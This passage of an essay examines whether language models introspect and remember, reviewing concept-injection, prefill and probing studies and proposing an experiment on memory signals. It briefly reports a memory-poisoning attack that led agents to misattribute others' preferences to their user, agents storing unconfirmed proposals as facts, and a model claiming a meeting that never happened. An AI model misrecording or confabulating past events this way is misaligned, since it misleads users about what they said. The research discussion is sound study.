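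Llama 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 are well behind current models, but *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, June 2026) reported that frontier models can sometimes recognise that someone else wrote earlier text in their turns.

### Injected thoughts and apples

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes close to the human task of separating thoughts from perceptions. He injected a concept such as bread while the model was reading an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to repeat the sentence or to say what word it was thinking about. All the models he compared did both well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. Lindsey doesn't find this very surprising, because the network may hold the words and the injected concept in different layers, and the wording of the question may determine which one it uses. The Opus models did much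 worse when he removed the instruction to answer immediately.

He also told models that researchers could inject thoughts into them, and asked whether they detected one. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept on about 20 per cent of trials. It never claimed to detect one in 100 trials without an injection. Answers counted as successes only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own words. In one failed trial with the concept "ocean", it denied noticing anything and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

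Lindsey tested whether the injection simply makes a model more likely to say yes, and found no such effect on unrelated questions to which the answer was no. He also tested whether the model claims a detection because that gives it an excuse to talk about the concept. When he invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, it still succeeded on 18 per cent of 50 trials.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that naming the concept is less impressive than it looks. They repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, and counted detection and naming separately. The table gives the range across the layers where they injected the concept, excluding incoherent replies.

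| Model | Detected an injection | Named the right concept | False alarms without injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 4–54% | 1–14% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4–32% | 1–13% | 0 of 50 |

When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75 per cent of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21 per cent. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it, but they weren't. Right guesses also tended to come later in the reply than wrong ones. When the researchers stopped injecting before the reply began, Qwen still detected about as many injections but named the right concept much less often at the middle and later layers. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual without identifying it, and name the right concept only when the continuing injection pushes them towards saying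 it.

They compare this to a 1977 paper in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often make up explanations of their own behaviour. If a model correctly detects an injection but then confidently and wrongly says it was about an apple, a single score for "introspection" can hide the difference between its accurate detection and its confabulated account of the content.

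Some of the detections may not be genuine either. At one of the layers and strengths where Qwen's results looked best, injection also led it to say in 29 per cent of replies that it felt as though it had hands, and to agree in 16 per cent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections into itself more often than it made either of these claims, but at many other layers it was just as likely to report an injection into another model.

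### Detecting something unusual

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that researchers have claimed too much. They set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The first is *privileged access*, which requires a report to depend on internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone. The second, which is much like Lindsey's fourth criterion, is that the model represents something about its own representations.

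Singh and colleagues show how easily an experiment can fail the first condition. Li Ji-An and colleagues had sorted sentences into two groups by a model's activations, and found that the model could learn from examples to predict a sentence's group. Many of the sentences described right or wrong actions, so the model could have predicted the group from the sentence's meaning. Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels before using them to define the groups, so the groups still depended on the activations but no longer matched the meaning. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have achieved by always choosing the larger group.

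Concept injection meets the first condition because the change is inside the network, not in the text. But an injection also puts the model in an unusual state, and a model could pass Lindsey's test by detecting only that. Lindsey suggests such an anomaly detector as a possible mechanism. To distinguish detecting an injection from detecting an unusual state, Singh and colleagues added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had otherwise reproduced the results for Claude, often classified these prompts as injected thoughts.

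That could be an artefact of the answer choices, which were only "injection" and "nothing". So Singh and colleagues added a third option for manipulated text. Llama performed close to chance and tended to answer "injection", while Qwen mostly answered "nothing".

Lederman and Mahowald's results are a little more favourable to the models. When they replaced the model's "Ok" near the start of the conversation with a stray word such as "Bread", without injecting anything, the models never claimed to detect an injection. So a visible oddity in the text isn't always enough to cause a false report. Telling a model that it is obsessed with bread probably changes its internal state much more than one stray word does. That would fit a detector that responds to unusual states whatever their cause.

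Singh and colleagues leave open the possibility that models can introspect, and they expect that developers could train a model to tell the two kinds of manipulation apart. They think this success still wouldn't meet their second condition, because a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity exceeded a threshold. Such a rule might be very accurate without representing the system's thoughts as thoughts. They also separate higher-order representation from source monitoring, since a system could represent the content of its own states without tracking where they came from, and a simple detector could identify the source without representing a state at all.

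### Whose intention was it?

In *Missing the Subject*, the philosopher Daria Zakharova objects to a broad definition of introspection, under which any system introspects if it represents its own mental states in a way that can guide its behaviour. She gives three arguments against applying the word to current language models.

Her first point is that there is no lasting subject to do the introspecting. Each step of a conversation is processed separately, possibly in a different data centre, and she sees no evidence of anything like a person's psychological continuity. A chatbot's talk about its thoughts is like a fictional character's diary, which may read as introspective although the character never existed.

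The way models recompute their activations gives this argument some support. A second copy of the same model, given the transcript, would arrive at the same prediction before the word "bread" and could disown the word on the first copy's behalf. Any system with the right weights and text has this access, so it doesn't require one continuing individual. The access can still make the verdict accurate. A lasting subject seems unnecessary if introspection is just a reliable way for a system to report its states, but if introspection has to provide self-knowledge, as Zakharova holds, an account of it has to specify whose knowledge it is.

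Zakharova's second argument is that models lack what philosophers call *immunity to error through misidentification*. A person who feels a headache, for example, may be wrong about its cause but not about whose headache it is. Models judge from public text, she argues, and the same text could equally support a judgement about another system. Her main example is a study in which a model estimated its own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. The model could have inferred the setting from what it had written, just as an outside reader could.

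This describes G.'s experiment with pirates and dragons well, because those judgements were about text the model read in a fresh conversation. It doesn't fit the bread experiment, in which the model's verdict changed while the public text stayed the same. But using internal information doesn't guarantee immunity. The linked models in *Mine or Yours?* did so and often mistook a partner's assignment for their own. The bread case is harder to classify. The pattern a researcher injected really was a state of the model, so the model correctly identified itself as the one in that state, but it was wrong about where the word came from.

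Finally, Zakharova argues that the broad definition covers too much. A laptop that slows down when its processor overheats monitors its own state and acts on the result, but nobody would call this introspection. Lindsey's criteria are stricter because they also require the system to describe its state accurately. Only the fourth criterion would exclude a laptop that displays a warning message when it overheats, and it is also the only one that nobody has directly shown a model to meet.

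### Authorship and the past

The prefill experiments concern whether a model chose the words already in its turn, within a single conversation. A chatbot that says "As you told me last Tuesday, your sister is allergic to nuts" chose those words. A perfect authorship check would confirm that it wrote the sentence and meant to, whether the allergy came from a saved note or was invented. The sentence would match the prediction made just before it, and the model's entropy would probably be low. An anomaly detector might not flag it either, because a nut allergy is ordinary to mention when planning a dinner. To find out whether a model can tell a record from an invention, researchers would have to keep the author the same and vary whether Tuesday's conversation left a record.

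## When would a signal be about the system's own memory?

Suppose researchers ran that experiment and found that a chatbot nearly always wrote "you told me" when it had a record of Tuesday's conversation, and hardly ever when it had none. The explanation might simply be that the memory store has a column giving the source of each note, and the software allows the words "you told me" only when that column reads "user". The column varies with where the content came from, and the system uses it, so it meets the definition of a source signal. A spreadsheet could have the same kind of column, so it would also count as remembering if a source signal were enough.

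### Why a label is too easy

Ordinary software often describes its own states. A server log entry such as "fetched note 4417 at 10:02" records something the server did, but nobody thinks the log makes the server remember. Defenders of the monitoring view could answer that a higher-order representation has to be about a state of the system, whereas a provenance tag is about a piece of text, but the log entry meets that condition too. The format doesn't clearly separate the two either. In Michel's version of Lau's theory, the brain's verdict consists of an address and a judgement ("101 is internally generated"), which looks a lot like a tag.

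A signal about a model's own memory would have to change with whether the present answer depends on a record, just as the output of Lau's discriminator can change with the sensory activity it classifies. A source label doesn't change in this way, because software writes it when saving a note and it stays the same whatever the model later does with the note. Suppose the note reads "sister: nut allergy (source: user)", but the model doesn't use it and writes "nuts" only because nut allergies are common. The label is still correct about the note, but it doesn't show whether the answer came from the note. The log doesn't show this either, because it records only that the software fetched the note.

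People might have any of four things in mind when they talk about a source signal in a language model:

- A *tag in the prompt*, which the model reads along with the note.
- A *readable pattern* in the activations, from which a researcher can work out the source of an answer, whether or not the model uses it.
- A *working signal*, which the model uses to hedge, to stand by a claim or to search its memory store again.
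- A *representation of remembering*, an internal state whose content is that the model is now remembering something.

### Tags in memory systems

A tag can be useful even if it has nothing to do with remembering. Spencer planted emails in which outsiders made unsupported claims, for example about a subscription, and asked 14 questions that invited a chatbot to repeat them. When one memory system stored each claim as a claim, linked to the person who made it, the chatbot never asserted one as fact in three attempts at each question. Two systems that rewrote everything as plain notes each failed on two of the 14 questions. There were also no failures with the raw transcript, which still showed who had sent each email. So keeping a record of who made each claim probably mattered more than the special storage format.

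Fourteen questions are too few to establish a difference, since a system with a true failure rate of up to about 19 per cent could still have no failures in 14. The systems also differed in how they searched and presented their notes. In a related test, labelling a claim "unconfirmed" didn't stop a chatbot from asserting it. Models can also be too cautious about sources. When Spencer gave a model the complete history, it declined to answer a few questions because the only evidence was an email from someone other than the user, such as a relative.

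A tag's accuracy also depends on what writes it, which in most memory systems is another language model. *Is it my preference?* (2026) tested three systems with messages designed to make an agent confuse other people's preferences with its user's. The researchers told each system to label every entry as the user's or someone else's. One system wrongly labelled 92 per cent of the planted entries as the user's, and the other two mislabelled all of them. These were attacks, so the error rate in ordinary use should be lower.

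But similar errors occur without an attacker. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined what two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, stored after they had proposed something and the user had not responded. The agents recorded 86 to 100 per cent of the proposals they kept as confirmed information or facts about the user. For example, a proposed menu without nuts "in case your sister has an allergy" could become the note "sister: nut allergy". With one of the two underlying models, turning memory on made the agents more likely to act as though the user had agreed, by 14 percentage points in Hermes and 11 in OpenJarvis.

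None of these experiments adds tags to an otherwise unchanged system and counts how often it then credits the wrong person. How much tags reduce misattribution is therefore still unknown.

### Reading the source from activations

Researchers have had more success using a model's internals to tell whether an answer is based on supplied text or on the weights. Early detectors relied largely on attention. Lookback Lens (2024) compared how much attention a model paid to the supplied text and to the words it had just written. ReDeEP (2024) scored the model's use of supplied text and its use of stored knowledge separately. Both were meant to detect answers the supplied text didn't support.

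Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, tried to detect the source of a model's answer directly. They took passages from Wikipedia and tested whether a model could supply a name from each one without seeing the passage. If it could, they deleted the name from the passage, so that the model had to answer from its weights. If it couldn't, they left the name in, so that the model had to read it. They then trained a *probe*, a simple classifier of the model's activations, to tell the two kinds of answer apart. Three models with 7 or 8 billion weights each produced about 25,000 examples.

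The probe scored 0.91 to 0.92 at the first word of the answer, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5. The best probes reached 0.96 at the end of the name. Classifiers given only the passages scored 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording explains a little of the probes' accuracy but not most of it.

The probe also worked on questions from other datasets without retraining. It correctly classified 92 to over 99 per cent of answers to SQuAD questions, which come with a passage, and 96 to over 99 per cent of answers to WebQuestions, which don't. A probe could do well here just by detecting whether there was a passage, so Brink and colleagues paired questions that a model could already answer with irrelevant passages. The probe still attributed 92 per cent of the answers to the weights. It did worse when the irrelevant passage happened to contain the right answer (0.72) and when the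 passage contradicted what the model had learned in training (0.77 to 0.81). The first case would be common in a chatbot's memory, where the word "nuts" might appear in a note about feeding squirrels.

In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) describe Computational Reality Monitoring, a method drawn from the psychology of reality monitoring. They ran each model with and without a passage and measured how its internal states differed. A classifier used this difference to predict whether the passage was probably in the model's training data, in which case the model could have continued it from its weights. The classifier's AUC was between 0.71 and 0.95 across nine models, where 0.5 is chance. Methods based on the probability the model assigned to the text reached 0.60 at most, while one based on attention did about as well as the classifier.

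This is weaker evidence about sources than the name suggests. A model may read a passage that it could have recited without seeing it, and Yu and colleagues say that their method cannot certify the source of any single answer. Their main test compared Wikipedia text from before March 2017 with text from after February 2018, so the classifier may partly have detected the age of a passage. They matched the passages by topic for three models, but that wouldn't remove the difference in age. On a third set of texts, the method did no better than chance.

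Probes often transfer less well than Brink's did. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained probes to tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones, then tried them on other sets of questions. Llama's probes kept 81 per cent of their advantage over always choosing the more common answer, while Gemma's and Qwen's lost all of theirs. Formatting can matter too. In a test on networks with random weights, *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) found that removing the numbers in front of the sentences cut a probe's accuracy on new text from between 21 and 29 per cent to about 12 per cent. But a failed transfer doesn't show that the information is missing, since the new format may just present it differently.

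A bigger difference between these experiments and the question about Tuesday is that the answers Brink and colleagues classed as weight-based were names the model had learned. A probe trained to detect recalled facts might not detect a conversation the model invented.

### From readable to used

A pattern that a researcher can read in a model's activations may play no role in the model's own processing. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) illustrates this with a probe that outperformed Lookback Lens. The probe reads the activations of an *observer* model as it processes finished text, and detects sentences that the source document doesn't support. The observer needn't have written any of that text, so the probe is picking up a relation between two texts, which any capable reader could detect.

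Even patterns in the model that wrote the answer may have no effect on its output. G. and Lindsey could easily read Llama's uncertainty about its next word from its activations while it processed its own replies, but changing this pattern hardly changed the uncertainty. Yu and colleagues added noise to the layers they had identified, and their classifier got worse. This shows where the information is, but to show that the model uses it, they would have had to measure a change in what the model wrote.

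Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, did measure this. They gave models a false claim, such as that grass is purple, and varied how much authority it had. Qwen went along with such claims about 90 per cent of the time when the prompt presented them as definite, and 14 per cent of the time when it presented them as an unverified rumour. The researchers found a direction in the activations that separated the two kinds of prompt. They then moved each "rumour" prompt along this direction to where its "definite" twin was, and left everything else unchanged:

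h′ = h + (z₁ − z₂) × s

Here *h* stands for the activations on the rumour prompt, *s* is the direction, and *z₁* and *z₂* are the positions of the definite and rumour prompts along it. The opposite swap was also made. Because the swapped values come from the model's normal processing, a change in the answer suggests that the model normally uses them.

The swaps changed which source the models followed, while swaps along random directions had almost no effect. Shih and colleagues report that the swaps closed 68 per cent of the gap in Qwen, 56 per cent in Llama and 30 per cent in OLMo. This measure adds the effects of both swaps, so complete control would be 200 per cent. The average swap moved Qwen about a third of the way and OLMo about a seventh, so the direction is one of several influences on the choice.

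It also worked poorly on other topics. A direction learned from questions about colours scored only 9 per cent on questions about materials, against 57 per cent for one learned from materials. With questions about states and countries, a direction learned on one topic separated high from low authority on the other almost perfectly (an AUC of at least 0.995), but changing it had almost no effect on the answers. The near-perfect separation therefore doesn't show that the model uses the direction. A stronger intervention might have worked, since the researchers changed only one layer at a time in that test, compared with eight for colours.

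The closest thing to a working signal for hedging is probably the "known entity" features in Claude, which suppress its default tendency to decline to answer. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) mentions earlier findings of similar directions for "I know this entity" and "I don't know this entity". Changing Claude's features changed whether it answered, so the model uses them. But they track whether a name is familiar, so they would help little with an invented conversation about a familiar subject.

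### What a higher-order theorist could accept

A higher-order theorist can reject tags because they don't classify any of the model's states. The model reads a tag as a person might read a date on the back of a photograph. The theorist can reject a readable pattern for a different reason. The pattern may vary with the model's states in the right way, but if it has no effect on the model, only the researcher is monitoring those states.

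A working signal is harder to reject. Lau's discriminator doesn't need any concepts, including the concept of memory. It needs to classify the system's own states and have a lasting influence on what the system believes. A theorist of this kind could accept a working signal that met both conditions, but would then have to accept that engineers could build one fairly easily. Singh and colleagues' threshold rule, which prints a message whenever some internal quantity is high enough, would still fail because printing a message doesn't change what the system believes.

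Other theorists require more. The philosopher David Rosenthal holds that a mental state is conscious when the person has a suitable thought that they are in that state, and the thought doesn't seem to them to come from inference. Mahr and Csibra think that remembering involves treating an event as grounded in one's own experience. On either view, the model would need to represent that it is remembering, and nobody has shown that a model does. Writing "I remember" can't be enough, since Claudius made much the same claim about a meeting that never took place. Lindsey's last criterion is meant to exclude reports that have no such representation behind them.

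| Candidate | What it is about | Could a higher-order theorist accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tag in the prompt | The stored text | No, because it stays the same whether or not the answer depends on the text |
| Readable pattern | Possibly the model's own processing | No, unless the model uses it |
| Working signal | The model's own processing, if it changes with what the answer depends on | Yes for a theorist like Lau, if it has a lasting effect on the model's beliefs |
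| Representation of remembering | The model's own state, as a case of remembering | Yes, if it is more than a disposition to say "I remember" |

A signal could pass all of this and still not be about the system's own memory. A person's memories are internal, but a chatbot's note about a past conversation is text in its context window. Brink's probe should give the same result for a note about Tuesday's conversation as for an encyclopedia article, because the model reads its answer from the window in both cases. In human terms, the probe detects reading, which is closer to perception than to memory. A signal about the model's own memory would have to distinguish a record of its own past conversations from any other text that someone might paste into the window. None of the probes described here is designed to do that.

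### How often "retrieved" would be right

Even a very good signal can be a poor guide when most claims are inventions. Suppose a signal marks 95 per cent of record-based claims as retrieved, and also 10 per cent of invented ones. If a share *i* of the chatbot's claims about the past is invented, the chance that a claim marked as retrieved really rests on a record is

0.95 × (1 − i) / (0.95 × (1 − i) + 0.10 × i)

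For every 1,000 claims, this works out as follows:

| Claims invented | Record-based claims marked "retrieved" | Invented claims marked "retrieved" | "Retrieved" is right | "Generated" is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 760 | 20 | 97% | 82% |
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 90% | 95% |
| 90% | 95 | 90 | 51% | 99% |

The signal separates the two kinds of claim equally well in every row, with a d' of about 2.9, and only the mix of claims changes. The top row might describe a chatbot with a good memory store whose user asks about things they really discussed. The bottom row is closer to a chatbot with few records whose user keeps asking where they left off. If a chatbot has no records at all, every "retrieved" is wrong.

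The probe results from Brink and colleagues show how much this can matter for real detectors. We can treat a probe's score on SQuAD as the rate at which it recognises text-based answers, and its errors on WebQuestions as false alarms. The Llama probe recognised 97.7 per cent of the text-based answers, with a false alarm rate of 4.5 per cent. The Mistral probe recognised 91.8 per cent, with a false alarm rate of 0.4 per cent. The two probes' average scores are almost the same, but if nine answers in ten came from the weights, a "text" label would be right 71 per cent of the time for Llama and 96 per cent for Mistral. These figures are only a rough guide, because the two sets of questions differ in other ways.

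Base rates are also a problem for the view that remembering requires a *reliable* signal. On that view, if the chatbot began inventing more conversations, it would no longer count as remembering what the user said about their sister's allergy, even if the record and the signal stayed the same. Defenders of the monitoring view can avoid this by requiring only that the signal depend on the record in the case at hand. Researchers would then have to test that dependence directly, since an overall accuracy score can't show it.

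### A test

The experiment needs a model whose activations researchers can read and change, and conversations that they control completely. It could go like this:

1. *Write the past first.* Following Spencer, software draws up the facts of fictional users' lives before anyone writes a conversation, so the researchers know exactly what happened. Invented users also prevent the model from answering out of its pretraining, as models did on research questions.
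2. *Match true and invented events.* The researchers write events in pairs that are equally likely and equally detailed, such as a sister who can't eat nuts and a sister who can't eat shellfish. A coin toss decides which one the user mentions.
3. *Remove the tags.* The notes lose their dates, authors and headings. Other text in the same format, such as an extract from a story or notes on another assistant's conversations, goes into the window beside them.
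4. *Change the records without notice.* The researchers ask the same question with the record in place, with it deleted and with "nuts" changed to "shellfish". Each time the model has to give its best answer and say whether it remembers the user telling it.
5. *Change the signal.* The researchers look for a source signal in half of the histories and test it on the other half, with new topics and formats. They then swap its value between matched runs, as Shih and colleagues did with authority.

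Deleting the record works better with a chatbot than with a person, because someone who loses a diary still remembers some of it, while the deletion leaves no trace if the model keeps nothing between requests. Sometimes the model will guess "nuts" without the record, which gives the researchers two identical answers to the same question, only one of which depends on a record. A signal that distinguishes the answers in such pairs can't be based on their content. To check that the signal doesn't just detect the presence of a record, the researchers would replace the deleted one with an unrelated record of the same length, which would sometimes mention nuts.

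Changing the record shows whether the answer depends on it. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) used a similar method with a passage about the Space Needle. It replaced "Seattle" with "New York" to make a model answer from the text, and replaced "Seattle" with a dash to make the model answer from its weights.

Swapping the signals is the most important step. If the signal is about the model's own memory, lowering it should turn "I remember you telling me it was nuts" into "I'm guessing, but perhaps nuts", without changing the answer. The researchers would also ask about the story and the other assistant's conversations, because a signal about the model's own past shouldn't affect claims about either.

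| Result | For the monitoring view | For the causal theory | For the view that signals are only bookkeeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without tags, the model can't separate records from inventions | The model doesn't remember, however accurate it is | It may still remember, if its answers follow the changed records | The tags were doing the work |
| Researchers can read the source, but changing the pattern doesn't change the model's claims | The model doesn't remember, because the pattern tells it nothing | The pattern is good evidence that an answer depends on a record | The pattern is a tool for researchers |
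| Changing the signal changes the claim and the content | Unclear, because the change may have disrupted retrieval itself | The signal may be part of the memory trace | Unclear |
| It changes the claim but not the content, and affects claims about any supplied text | The signal is about reading, not remembering | No change | Strong support, since the signal works like a tag inside the network |
| It changes only claims about the model's own past, and follows the records | The model has the kind of signal that the argument for models requires | The model remembers before and after the change | Its defenders have to say what is still missing |

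To test the simulation theory as well, researchers should give some of the fictional users habits, such as ordering the same dish every week. If every fact were random, a model without the records could do no better than chance, and researchers could not learn whether it reconstructs the past reliably. If the model still gets most questions about these habits right after researchers delete the records, a simulation theorist could count its answers as memories, while a causal theorist would count them as good guesses.

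The last row would be the best result for the monitoring view, but it also shows the limits of the test. Suppose the researchers lower the signal and the model calls its answer a guess, while the answer still changes whenever they change the record. Defenders of the monitoring view would conclude that the model has stopped remembering. Causal theorists would compare it to the painter, who remembers the farm but believes he is making it up. Both sides would agree on every measurement, so further swaps couldn't settle what "remember" means.

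The result also wouldn't show that the model consciously remembers. A working signal might be enough for a theorist like Lau if it also resisted correction. To test this, the researchers should tell the model that its memory store is faulty and see whether the signal changes or only the wording of the reply. Rosenthal would require evidence that the model represents itself as remembering. A swap that changes the claim without changing the content doesn't provide it, because a simple switch between two ways of phrasing an answer could produce the same result. Such a switch should affect only the wording, so the researchers could check whether the signal also changes what the model does next, such as whether it searches the store again or gives way when the user denies mentioning nuts.
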